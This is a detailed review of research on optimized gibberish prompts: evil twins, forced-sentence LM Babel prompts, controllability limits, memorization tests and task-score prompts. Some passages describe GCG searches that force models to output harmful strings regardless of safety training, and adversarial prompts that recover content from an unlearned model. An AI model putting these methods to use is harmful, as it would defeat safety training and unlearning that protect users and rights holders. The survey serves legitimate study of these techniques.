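Many twins are only partly unreadable. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. It keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The guess is fluent but preserves less of the request than the twin does, because it omits the instruction to name exactly two ways. Answers to it are probably longer and differently arranged.

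Related words also appear after cold starts, so they can't all be left over from the starting string. The cold start for the question about atomic weapons ended at a string that reads, without its unprintable characters, "Cuandoństw XIV вітёп nuclearęż использова". "Cuando" is Spanish for "when", and "использова" is the stem of the Russian verb for "use". A reader who knows both languages could guess the question from "when … nuclear … use". For "Calculate 7 times 5.", a cold start produced "Seven jiresf times fünf aws", where "fünf" is German for "five". These strings resemble the macaronic words that Millière built by hand for image models, but a search assembled them.

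These two strings had divergences of 7.5 and 8.8, so they are looser matches than the best twins. They still suggest that a twin often works as a list of keywords in several languages. People find it hard to read partly because few people know all the languages, and partly because so much other text surrounds the keywords.

It is less clear what the surrounding text contributes. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) removed one source of confusion by training a small model on children's stories with a tokenizer of 46,137 whole words, so the search could not use word fragments. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a 19-word string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom" and ends with "dancers".

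Apart from "Tom", hardly any of these words has an obvious connection to the sentence. The twin of a sentence in which Bob shows people a picture he has printed does not contain "Bob", but it does contain "Timothy", "Pete", "display", "page" and "show". So nonsense prompts do not depend on broken words, and they do not always contain recognizable keywords that would explain their effect. The rest of the string also matters, since Melamed and colleagues found that replacing one token with a placeholder generally affects twins more than natural prompts. A direct test of the keyword explanation would be to strip a twin down to its recognizable words, such as "aerate soil two ways", and measure the divergence again.

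### A comparison that favours the twins

GPT-4's guesses are a weak standard for what fluent English can do. GPT-4 could not compute the divergence and was told to keep its prompts brief, and the researchers picked one of its five suggestions at random. The versions of the search used separate guesses, so the full results often list several guesses for the same request, and these vary a great deal.

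| Request | Guess that began the warm start | Twin found from it | Another guess by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| What is the major cause of the ice age? | 14.7 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| A request to pick out the verb in "I ran as fast as I could" | 15.9 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Name five common sources of air pollution | 10.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

The guess that scored 0.7, "What is the star formation process?", is much closer to the original than the twin is. A fluent sentence can score better than the gibberish if it is the right one, and GPT-4 found this one without any search. These four requests are examples where a second guess did well. For the request about AI, the other two guesses scored 18.1 and 20.8, so all three were worse than the twin.

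A fairer comparison would optimize the fluent prompts too, for example by generating thousands of paraphrases and keeping the one with the lowest divergence. The closest evidence comes from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, who searched for prompts that were both fluent and effective. Their prompts nearly matched real questions on both measures, although the search targeted one answer per question rather than a whole distribution. The Vicuna results therefore show that a prompt doesn't have to be readable to produce a close match, but not that gibberish has any advantage over English.

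### Newer and smaller models

Melamed and colleagues repeated the warm-start search on three other models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B, using requests to write code, and reported similar results. The 2025 follow-up ran the search on 17 open models, including versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Each model got 1,200 prompts, 300 from each of four collections. The search ran for up to 500 rounds, stopped early if the divergence fell to 5, and counted as successful if the final divergence was 10 or less.

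About three quarters of the searches succeeded, but the rate depended heavily on the model, from 96 percent for the base version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 44 percent for the base version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. Training a model to follow instructions had no consistent effect, roughly doubling the successes for that Qwen model but reducing them for the largest SmolLM2 model. A limit of 10 is also loose, since it allows prompts that make a typical answer 22,000 times less probable than it is after the original prompt.

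Within a family, larger base models usually yielded fewer twins. The three sizes of SmolLM2 yielded 1,144, 1,073 and 887, and the two sizes of Llama 3.2 yielded 891 and 638. The largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters, because the search needs a lot of memory, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models. If it does, close twins for today's largest models may be difficult to find even with full access to them.

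### Transfer to other models

A twin is a piece of text, so researchers can give it to models they cannot run the search on. Melamed and colleagues sent the 100 warm-start twins from Vicuna to a range of open and commercial models. GPT-4 then compared each response with the original request and scored it 3 if it faithfully answered the request, 2 if it got the general idea, and 1 if it was completely wrong.

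| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (source of the twins) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Every model except Claude 3 Haiku got the top rating for more than half of the twins. Vicuna gave a completely wrong response to only 7 of the 100 strings that the search had found for it, which addresses the earlier worry that a prompt could have a low divergence score and still rarely work.

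Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna. This makes more sense if Gemini Pro inferred the likely request from the twin's recognizable words than if the twin is a code fitted to Vicuna's peculiarities. Responses based on such an inference would rate well because the rating scale is much looser than the divergence. For example, a response to "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" would presumably earn a 3 for the original request about AI, even though that paraphrase has a divergence of 14.0. The ratings therefore show that the topic and the task carried over, but not whether other models give the twin and the original the same distribution of answers.

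The OpenAI and Anthropic models were rarely rated 2 and often rated 1, while Vicuna and its close relative Llama 2 were mostly rated 2 or higher. Commercial models may have replied more often that the text made no sense, which is a reasonable reaction to gibberish but would count as a failure here. If so, part of the difference between Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Haiku comes from how readily each model guesses rather than from what it can extract from the string.

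The test has other gaps. The same model supplied the starting guesses, took part as a contestant, and did all the grading. It would help to know how the original requests and the bare keywords score on this scale. An article from the university, GW Engineering's *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins* (2025), suggests that transfer may point to a "higher level shared representation of prompts across different models". That is possible, but models trained on overlapping text would all interpret "aerate soil" the same way, so shared vocabulary could produce the same ratings. The article also shows a twin and its original getting the same response from ChatGPT-4o, which extends the finding to a slightly later model, but with only one example. The models in the table are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would respond.

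### Large and small versions of one model

Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but learned from the same text in the same order, allows a stricter test of transfer. The researchers ran cold-start searches on seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 100 sentences from a collection of everyday descriptions. They then measured the divergence of every prompt on every size, so this test did not rely on a model's ratings. The smallest and largest models gave these averages:

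| Prompts found on | Tested on 70 million | Tested on 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| 6.9 billion | 18.0 | 19.7 |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer very well from large models to small ones, but less well from small models to large ones. They compare a prompt's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the model where they found it. Moving from the smallest model to the largest roughly doubles the divergence (from 13.3 to 28.5), while moving from the largest to the smallest slightly lowers it (from 19.7 to 18.0).

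But large Pythia models give higher divergences even for prompts found on them, which exaggerates the contrast. Comparing transferred prompts with prompts found on the model being tested accounts for this. On the largest model, prompts from the smallest give divergences 44 percent higher than its own prompts do (28.5 against 19.7). On the smallest model, prompts from the largest give divergences 35 percent higher than its own do (18.0 against 13.3). By this measure, prompts transfer with a substantial loss in both directions, and the asymmetry is modest. Even models with identical training data evidently respond to nonsense in partly different ways.

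### How many prompts could have the same effect

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, to study what prompts can make a language model do in general. A given text x₀ is the starting state, and the prompt u, which comes before it, is the control. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model continue x₀ with y when it always picks the most probable token. The reachable set contains all such outputs. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of pairs (x₀, y) if y is unreachable for at most a fraction ε of the pairs.

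They proved a limit for self-attention, the part of a model in which the tokens exchange information. The output of a self-attention layer at each token is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens it can draw on, and some of these belong to the fixed text x₀. If the fixed text pushes the output away from the target by more than k prompt tokens could offset, no prompt of that length can reach the target:

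target unreachable if (push away from the target) > k × γ

The number γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the token vectors. The limit grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can reach more outputs. But the limit applies to a single layer, and a complete model has dozens of layers with other operations in between.

For complete models, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts, using GCG for those of four to ten tokens and a simpler method for shorter ones. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and tried to make three models produce a chosen next token. With prompts of up to ten tokens, they could produce the token that came next in the article more than 97 percent of the time. For the model's 75 most likely next tokens, the rate was at least 85 percent. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it was 46 percent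 on Falcon-7B. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could sometimes turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. These rates are minimums, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

These experiments test whether at least one prompt leads to a given output, not how many do. For single-token outputs, counting partly answers the second question. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts but only 32,000 possible next tokens, so each token must be the top choice after more than 10⁴⁰ prompts on average. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, because nearly all strings are, so it would be surprising if no nonsense prompt could produce a particular word.

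The same argument does not work for evil twins. There are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens but about 10⁹⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens, so most 200-token texts cannot be the top output of any 20-token prompt. A twin also has to match the probabilities of many long answers at once. Bhargava and colleagues list this task, steering a model's output towards a chosen distribution, as an open problem in their field. Twins could be common only if models give nearly the same answers to a great many different strings. That is plausible for a model trained on misspelled, multilingual and badly formatted text, where the same request appears in many damaged forms, but counting could not have predicted this property of trained models.

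## Nonsense prompts that force one exact sentence

Success is easier to check for an LM Babel prompt than for an evil twin, because an LM Babel prompt either produces its target sentence or doesn't, while an evil twin can work to varying degrees.

Cherepanova and Zou took 200 target texts from each of four sources: first sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and a collection of harmful strings. For each target, they used GCG to search for a 20-token prompt. They did this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model. A prompt succeeded if the reply contained the target word for word when the model always chose its most probable token. The reply could continue after the target, and often did.

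| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Safety training did not make harmful targets harder to force than ordinary ones.

The rates may be slightly too high. Of the 23 successful prompts that Cherepanova and Zou print, two led to replies that differ from the target by a word, such as "if you have any questions" instead of "if you have questions". But some failures also came close. For the target "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza", Vicuna wrote a standard encyclopedia opening but attributed the album to Glintshake, a Russian post-hardcore band. When the researchers also accepted replies that a separate model judged very similar to the target, Vicuna-7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences rose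 from 66 to 80 percent.

### How much a prompt can specify

For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91 percent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71 percent on Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rate fell below 20 percent on Vicuna-7B and below 10 percent on Llama 2 7B. Increasing the prompt length from 20 to 30 tokens raised the rate on Llama 2 7B from 40 to 67 percent for Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 percent for headlines. When the targets were strings of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

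Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a nonsense prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, because each later token also depends on the ones before it. But in ordinary prose, earlier words usually make later ones easier to predict, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The amount of information a prompt can carry explains more of the pattern. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice of one token from 32,000 carries log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits.

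20-token prompt: 20 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 299 bits

22 random tokens: 22 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 329 bits

As with 200-token answers, there are too few prompts to produce every text. The 2²⁹⁹ possible prompts can produce at most about one in a billion of the 2³²⁹ openings of 22 tokens. This limit applies to any search method and any model with this vocabulary.

Ordinary prose needs far fewer bits because the model can predict much of it. Specifying a text with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. For Llama 2 7B, the natural prompts in these experiments averaged about 5.9 bits per token (4.1 in natural logarithms). At that rate, a 22-token sentence needs about 130 bits, less than half of what a 20-token prompt can carry.

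This illustrative arithmetic only bounds what is possible. A search may fail to find a prompt that exists, and some likely sentences may have no prompt. Ten random tokens need only 150 bits, so counting alone doesn't rule them out, yet searches for random targets almost always failed. The search evidently uses only part of a prompt's capacity. On Llama 2 7B, it usually managed prose targets of up to ten tokens (about 59 bits at most) and rarely managed those above 22 tokens (130 bits or more). If its practical limit lies between these figures, random strings of nine or more tokens are too long for it. A 30-token prompt would raise that limit.

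Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a similar test with soft prompts, adjusting a single input vector until a model reproduced a given text with more than 99 percent of its tokens correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by similar amounts in both cases, about 4,870 and 4,540 bits, so the limit depended on how unpredictable the text was rather than on its length. The vectors also fell well short of their theoretical capacity. A vector for the smallest Llama 3 model could in principle hold 32,768 bits, but the measured reduction was only about 2,120.

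The evidence that predictable targets are easier to force is weaker for LM Babel. Cherepanova and Zou saw the expected trend in the averages for their four sources, but no clear trend among individual sentences. The relationship may disappear for single tokens. Among the tokens that Bhargava and colleagues could force, unlikely ones did not need longer prompts than likely ones. This is compatible with the counting argument, because even a token with a probability of one in a billion takes only 30 bits to specify, and two prompt tokens can carry that much.

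### What the strings contain

This prompt made Llama 2 7B write "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States."

> `:::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in}}{\) Minnesota edit{{ Unity Jiri:[texte`

A person could guess from "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota" that the prompt relates to an encyclopedia article about a road in Minnesota. The fragment "hen" gives the start of the road's name, but nobody could work out the sentence from these clues.

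On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occur in its target. Prompts that share more tokens with their targets were not significantly more successful (the correlation was 0.06), so copying the target's words doesn't explain which prompts work. Other tokens relate to the target's source. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "ipedia", which never occur in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". Cherepanova and Zou suggest that such prompts exploit associations the models learned from their training data, which probably included a lot of text from Wikipedia and news sites. In terms of the counting argument, "wiki" would use only one token to make a sentence of the form "X is a Y" more likely, leaving the rest of the prompt to specify X and Y.

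Although these prompts have a perplexity as high as that of random tokens, they are not entirely disordered. Cherepanova and Zou joined the prompts into one long text and calculated its conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a token is when the token before it is known:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) × log [p(x, y) / p(x)]

The reported values are 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for nonsense prompts and 12.06 for natural prompts. The value for nonsense prompts is about a fifth of the way from that for random strings to that for natural prompts.

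All three values seem too high for this formula. A set of 800 prompts with 20 tokens each contains only about 16,000 pairs of neighbouring tokens, so many tokens occur just once or twice, which leaves little uncertainty about what follows them. The reported values look more like the entropy of the pairs themselves, which can be at most log₂ 16,000 ≈ 14. If so, the result means that nonsense prompts repeat pairs of tokens more often than random strings do. Stock fragments such as "wiki" and the many brackets could cause this even if the prompts have nothing like grammar. Still, the prompts differ from random strings, and Llama 2's internal representations also separate the two.

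### Asking the model to repeat the sentence

Cherepanova and Zou compared their strings with natural prompts that directly asked for the target, using "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target itself. They again reported logarithms of perplexity, which the following table converts to perplexity for the Wikipedia sentences. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model assigned a probability of 1 to every token in the target.

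| Model | Nonsense prompt | "Repeat this sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.2 | 1.04 |

On Llama 2, the nonsense prompts made the target much more probable than the plain request did. On Vicuna, the plain request was slightly better. The Llama 2 result probably has more to do with how the model opens its replies than with how well it understands the prompts. Llama 2's chat model tends to begin with a phrase such as "Sure! Here's a famous quote", as it does in an example from a 2024 study of memorization. The measure assumes that the reply begins with the target, so such an opening counts heavily against the plain request even if the model then repeats the sentence perfectly. The search for a nonsense prompt, however, rewards replies that start with the target. The Llama 2 result is also described as covering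 "successful" nonsense prompts, and leaving out the failures would favour them further. A fairer comparison would count how often each kind of prompt gets the sentence anywhere in the reply.

### Nonsense prompts as keys to memorized text

If a short string can make a model produce a long text, the model may already have stored that text. This matters for unlearning, which means training a model to forget something without rebuilding it from scratch. Cherepanova and Zou tested a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They searched for prompts that would make the model produce each of 60 texts about the series, and found them for 36 percent of the texts, compared with 66 percent on the original model. They conclude that unlearning made the content harder to reach but did not remove it.

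The result is weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than it seems, because several of the targets are false. One gives Hermione a white cat called Snowy, and another has Harry catch his first snitch in his fifth year. A model that outputs these sentences isn't recalling the books. The counting argument is a simpler explanation for the difference between the two models. The targets averaged 3.19 for the original model and 4.28 for the unlearned one. If these figures are also logarithms, the targets carried about 4.6 bits per token before unlearning and 6.2 afterwards, so the prompt had to supply more of the information. Forcing both models to output sentences about unrelated subjects would show whether the unlearned one had simply become harder to steer.

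Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the idea of a key into a test of memory. They compare the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

They consider a text from the training data memorized if the ratio is above 1, reasoning that whatever the prompt doesn't supply must come from the model's weights. Nobody can try every prompt, so their program searches with GCG, starting from five random tokens. It removes a token after each success and adds five after a failure. One four-token prompt it found, "urgesTOBE quote!", produces the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question."

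On Pythia-1.4B, 47 percent of famous quotations passed the test. No sentences from news articles published after the model's training passed, nor did any of 100 strings of random tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues take both results as a sign that the test is robust against false positives. But by the counting argument, the random strings would almost certainly have failed on any model.

The news sentences are a better control, but besides being new to the model, they tend to contain more hard-to-predict names and details than quotations do. ChatGPT's paraphrases of the quotations are closer in style, and 11 percent of them passed. Schwarzschild and colleagues interpret the drop from 47 to 11 percent as evidence that the test detects exact wording. But the test may also pass sentences the model hasn't memorized, since the model had probably never seen most of the paraphrases, although some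 may have stayed close to the originals.

A perfect search could make the test much less reliable. Unseen prose takes 5.9 bits per token under Llama 2, about 40 percent of the 15 bits that each prompt token can carry, so in principle many unseen sentences could have prompts less than half their length. A ratio above 1 is evidence of memorization mainly because GCG is too weak to find such prompts.

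Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found a case that supports this concern. They found a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, a ratio of 1.05 target tokens per prompt token. Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Wayne Gretzky's well-known line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" is 17 tokens long and needed a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. The prompt for Brunson's remark supplies much of the text directly, including the words "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", while the Gretzky prompt has no such overlap.

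Cooper and colleagues had to relax the definition of success to get these results, because the original software was unreliable when they ran it. In 11 of 16 runs, it reported success for a prompt that failed to produce the target when they generated a reply. They don't claim that this affected the published results. They instead counted a prompt as successful if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the target's tokens was at least 0.9. A prompt can meet this threshold even if the model doesn't write the target when it always picks the most probable token. The Brunson prompt therefore casts doubt on the approach but may not meet the original definition.

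They propose running the same procedure on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorization only for texts that score higher than those. To show why this comparison is needed, they asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, to repeat the openings of Wikipedia articles. It repeated 70.1 percent of the 3,000 openings from its training data exactly, and 70.6 percent of 3,000 it had never seen. Getting a model to produce a training text this way is not evidence that the model memorized it, because the prompt contains the text.

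Soft prompts make the problem worse. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced Llama 2 to give answers about fictional authors invented for testing unlearning. On average, this took 2.95 added vectors for a model trained on the answers, 3.07 for the original model, which had not been trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the versions that had unlearned them. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test could not distinguish a model that had unlearned the answers from one that had never been trained on them. Chen and colleagues think that prompts made of real tokens may suit such audits better because they are weaker.

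A search run without access to the target text would give stronger evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe such a test on the same unlearned Harry Potter model. They optimized prompts to get an affirmative answer to a question, without giving the search any information about the correct answer. They report eliciting 57 percent of the Harry Potter responses from the original model and 50 percent from the unlearned one. If the search had no access to the answers, the correct ones must have come from the model. But the chart they cite for these figures shows how many texts were compressible, a test in which the search uses the target text, so it is unclear which test the percentages describe.

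### Whether forcing a sentence shows reading

Soft-prompt experiments show that forcing an output need not involve meaning. Chen and colleagues used a single vector to make a model output 150 random characters, which contain nothing to understand. Those characters take about 980 bits to encode, more than three times what 20 tokens can carry. A search limited to real tokens has fewer options, so it has to rely more on what the model already predicts. Tokens such as "wiki" and "Minnesota" seem to work through their usual associations, which is at least a small part of what people do when they read. But associating a token with a topic is much looser than understanding an instruction. The prompts are also fragile and often fail when one token is removed.

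The text a model writes after the target is better evidence that the model reads the prompt, because the search did not optimize that text. One prompt that forced a headline about a crack in a wall at Manchester Airport contained the words "Liverpool Gazette", and Llama 2 went on to attribute the story to that paper. Another made Vicuna describe a genus of worms, and the model added that people commonly call them "stophibian", apparently from the fragment "Steophib" in the prompt. In both cases, the model used part of the gibberish as information. After a third target, Llama 2 wrote that the code it had received was hard to understand. Cherepanova and Zou print these replies as examples and don't say how common they are. In many of their other examples, the reply stops after the target or elaborates on it without any obvious use of the rest of the prompt.

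## Nonsense and irrelevant prompts that improve task scores

An LM Babel prompt only has to produce one sentence. A search can instead reward accuracy on a whole task, such as deciding whether film reviews are positive. Because the same prompt is used with every input, it has to affect how the model treats each one rather than force a single output. That makes a high score more interesting than producing one sentence, although a prompt can also score well for mundane reasons, such as making the most common answer more likely.

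### Filling in blanks

Shin and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. The program placed a film review first, then a few searched tokens, then a blank. To turn the model's guesses for the blank into a verdict, it added up the probabilities of the words that stood for each verdict:

P(positive) = Σ P(blank = w), over all words w that stand for "positive"

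It chose these label words automatically too, and some were odd. One set for "positive" was "partnership", "extraordinary" and the fragment "bla". For comparison, the researchers wrote "this movie was" before the blank and used "fantastic" and "terrible" as label words.

| Task | Model | Human-written prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% |
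| Recalling facts | BERT | 31.1% | 43.3% |

The sentiment scores don't isolate the effect of the gibberish, because AutoPrompt's prompt and the human-written one also used different label words. Using three label words per sentiment instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points on BERT and 10 on RoBERTa, while the number of prompt tokens made little difference. The gain on RoBERTa is larger than AutoPrompt's advantage over the human-written prompt on that model.

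With a searched prompt, RoBERTa reached 69.3 percent accuracy on inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chance accuracy was 33.3 percent. The researchers report no human-written prompt for this test. In preliminary trials on two other datasets, neither human-written nor searched prompts did much better than chance.

Recalling facts required a separate prompt for each of 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a musician's genre. The researchers barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data, so that the search could not put common answers in the prompt. For the position an athlete plays, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which includes positions from several sports. The human-written version, "plays in … position", does not indicate that the subject is sport. The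 human-written prompt for capitals, "is the capital of", is hard to misunderstand, and it scored 73.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for the optimized prompt.

Optimized prompts do better on facts partly because the human prompts they are compared with are weak. Jiang, Xu and colleagues raised the score from 31.1 to 39.6 percent by collecting and paraphrasing readable prompts and combining their answers (*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, 2019). Some of the advantage may also come from guessing. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that when one answer dominates the training data, their prompts often just make that answer more likely.

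One of their experiments limited how much BERT could rely on guessing or recall. The researchers gave BERT a sentence containing the answer but replaced the true answer with a false one, for example changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. BERT gave the false answer 56.4 percent of the time with AutoPrompt's strings and 28.0 percent with human-written prompts, so the strings evidently helped it find the right item in the sentence. However, the researchers had rerun AutoPrompt's search on similarly altered sentences and had not adjusted the human-written prompts.

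### Learning prompts by trial and error

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, searched without gradients from the model being prompted. They trained a small network to write prompts by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out prompts, received a numerical reward for each and gradually wrote more of the kind that scored well. For classification, the reward for each training example was:

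reward = λ × [P(correct label) − highest P(any wrong label)]

The factor λ is larger when the model classifies the example correctly. This discourages prompts that make one label very probable whatever the input.

The network was trained on only 16 examples per label. On seven sets of reviews and news stories, its five-token prompts gave RoBERTa-large an average accuracy of 75.8 percent, compared with 68.6 for short human-written prompts and 72.2 for worked examples. The paper gives the average for full written instructions as 58.5, but the seven scores in its table average 66.7. AutoPrompt averaged only 56.7 with so little data, so searched prompts do not always beat human-written ones.

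Some of the successful prompts are unintelligible. "imentariesariesaryary" sorted news into four topics with about 80 percent accuracy, while the human-written "News:" reached 76.9 percent. Others are easier to explain. Words such as "Absolutely", "downright" and "Totally" kept appearing in the prompts for sentiment. When Deng and colleagues used "Absolutely" alone, RoBERTa-large scored 91.7 percent on film reviews, compared with 92.5 percent for the five-token prompts and 82.8 percent for the human-written one. "Absolutely" is not an instruction, but it sits between the review and the blank the model fills in, where "great" or "terrible" follows it naturally.

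The researchers also searched for prompts that made GPT-2 rewrite negative restaurant reviews as positive ones and vice versa. They generated 32 versions of each review, kept the one with the highest reward, and scored it for content, style and fluency together.

| Prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6 |
| Five random tokens | 34.7 |
| Human-written (average of three) | 53.4 |
| Best human-written | 62.3 |
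| RLPrompt (average of three) | 61.4 |

Random tokens barely helped, so the effect depends on the specific gibberish in the prompt. Almost all of the gain was in content, meaning that the model stayed closer to the original review. This fits the words in the prompts, such as "Comparison", "contrasts", "Fixed" and "Changed", which suggest that two versions of a text will follow. But the best of three human-written prompts scored slightly higher than the average gibberish one. It introduced the review as "some text" and the output as a more positive or more negative rewrite.

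Deng and colleagues then restricted each token to the 20 with the highest probability under GPT-2, given the previous tokens. The prompts became readable, such as "I love my life (", but scored only about 47. They expressed the desired mood but contained no instruction to rewrite the text. Since a readable prompt could score 62.3, the low score reflects the limits of this restricted search rather than an effect of readability itself.

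### Which prompts work on other models

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, repeated the fact-recall searches on 15 models. AutoPrompt's prompts scored an average of 32.6 percent when tested on the model that had produced them, while human-written prompts averaged 22.0 percent. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9 percent. All four sizes of GPT-2 scored below that with either kind of prompt.

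Prompts found on the smaller version of BERT scored 50.1 percent on that model and 47.0 percent on the larger version, but only 4.7 percent on the smallest GPT-2. Their average across all 15 models was 26.9 percent, no better than always giving the most common answer. To improve transfer, the researchers split the search between two models, with one proposing replacement tokens and the other choosing among them. Using BERT to propose and the largest T5 model to choose raised the average to 29.5 percent. On that T5 model, these prompts scored 44.5 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for prompts found using T5 alone. Other pairings helped little or made transfer worse.

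| Prompts found on | Real English words | Average accuracy on 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and T5 | 86.0% | 29.5% |
| BERT | 81.7% | 26.9% |
| T5 | 71.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-2 | 68.8% | 18.9% |

The prompts with more English words transferred better, probably because models trained on English share many associations with whole words but fewer with fragments. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that the more general prompts depended less on word order and spread their information more evenly across tokens. The link with word order is less consistent, since BERT's prompts transferred better than T5's but kept less of their original accuracy after shuffling (23 percent, compared with 36 percent for T5's). With so few sets of prompts, these patterns are suggestive at most.

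The gibberish prompts from *RLPrompt* transferred between models more easily. Two-token prompts for classifying film reviews, learned on the smaller RoBERTa model, scored 88.2 percent on that model and 89.9 percent on the larger one. The task has only two possible answers, though, and a word like "Absolutely" would make a verdict a likely continuation for most models.

### Worked examples cut down to fragments

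Deleting tokens can also turn a prompt into apparent gibberish. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) removes tokens from the few solved examples that people often put before a new problem. The remaining fragments can work better than the full text and often outscore RLPrompt's strings. The improvement did not depend on which examples the researchers started with. The study presents this as support for its "Partial Context Hypothesis" and as a link between natural prompts and the "secret language" of earlier searches.

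The fragments come from correct examples of the task, so a model may still pick up the answer labels and the layout even when the sentences are no longer grammatical. The result shows that a prompt does not need grammatical sentences to score well. It is weaker evidence that meaningless text can teach a model a task, because the original text was meaningful.

### Instructions about something else

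In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) started from text meant to be unrelated to the task. Most of their prompts are readable English, so they are irrelevant rather than nonsensical. The one they chose for a set of school mathematics problems gives the model the role of an archivist who burns a scroll until one symbol survives.

The search needs only the model's answers. The language model Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 candidate prompts, and a filter rejects any that contain forbidden words, which for mathematics include "number", "equation", "calculate" and "proof". The program measures each remaining prompt's accuracy on training questions, and Qwen3.5-27B rewrites the best five into 24 new ones. After three rounds of rewriting, or about 96 candidates in all, the program uses a separate set of questions to choose a winner from the leading prompts. The researchers then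 test the winner on questions that were not used in the search.

They did this for four models on seven benchmarks, which cover school and competition mathematics, medicine, murder mysteries and science at several levels. The comparisons included zero-shot chain of thought, which prompts a model to reason step by step without examples, and PromptWizard, a program that optimizes relevant instructions for each benchmark.

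| Model | Chain of thought | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

Irrelevant prompts were clearly best only on the largest model. Chain-of-thought prompting did slightly better on the smallest model, and another standard prompt averaged 37.9 on the Llama model.

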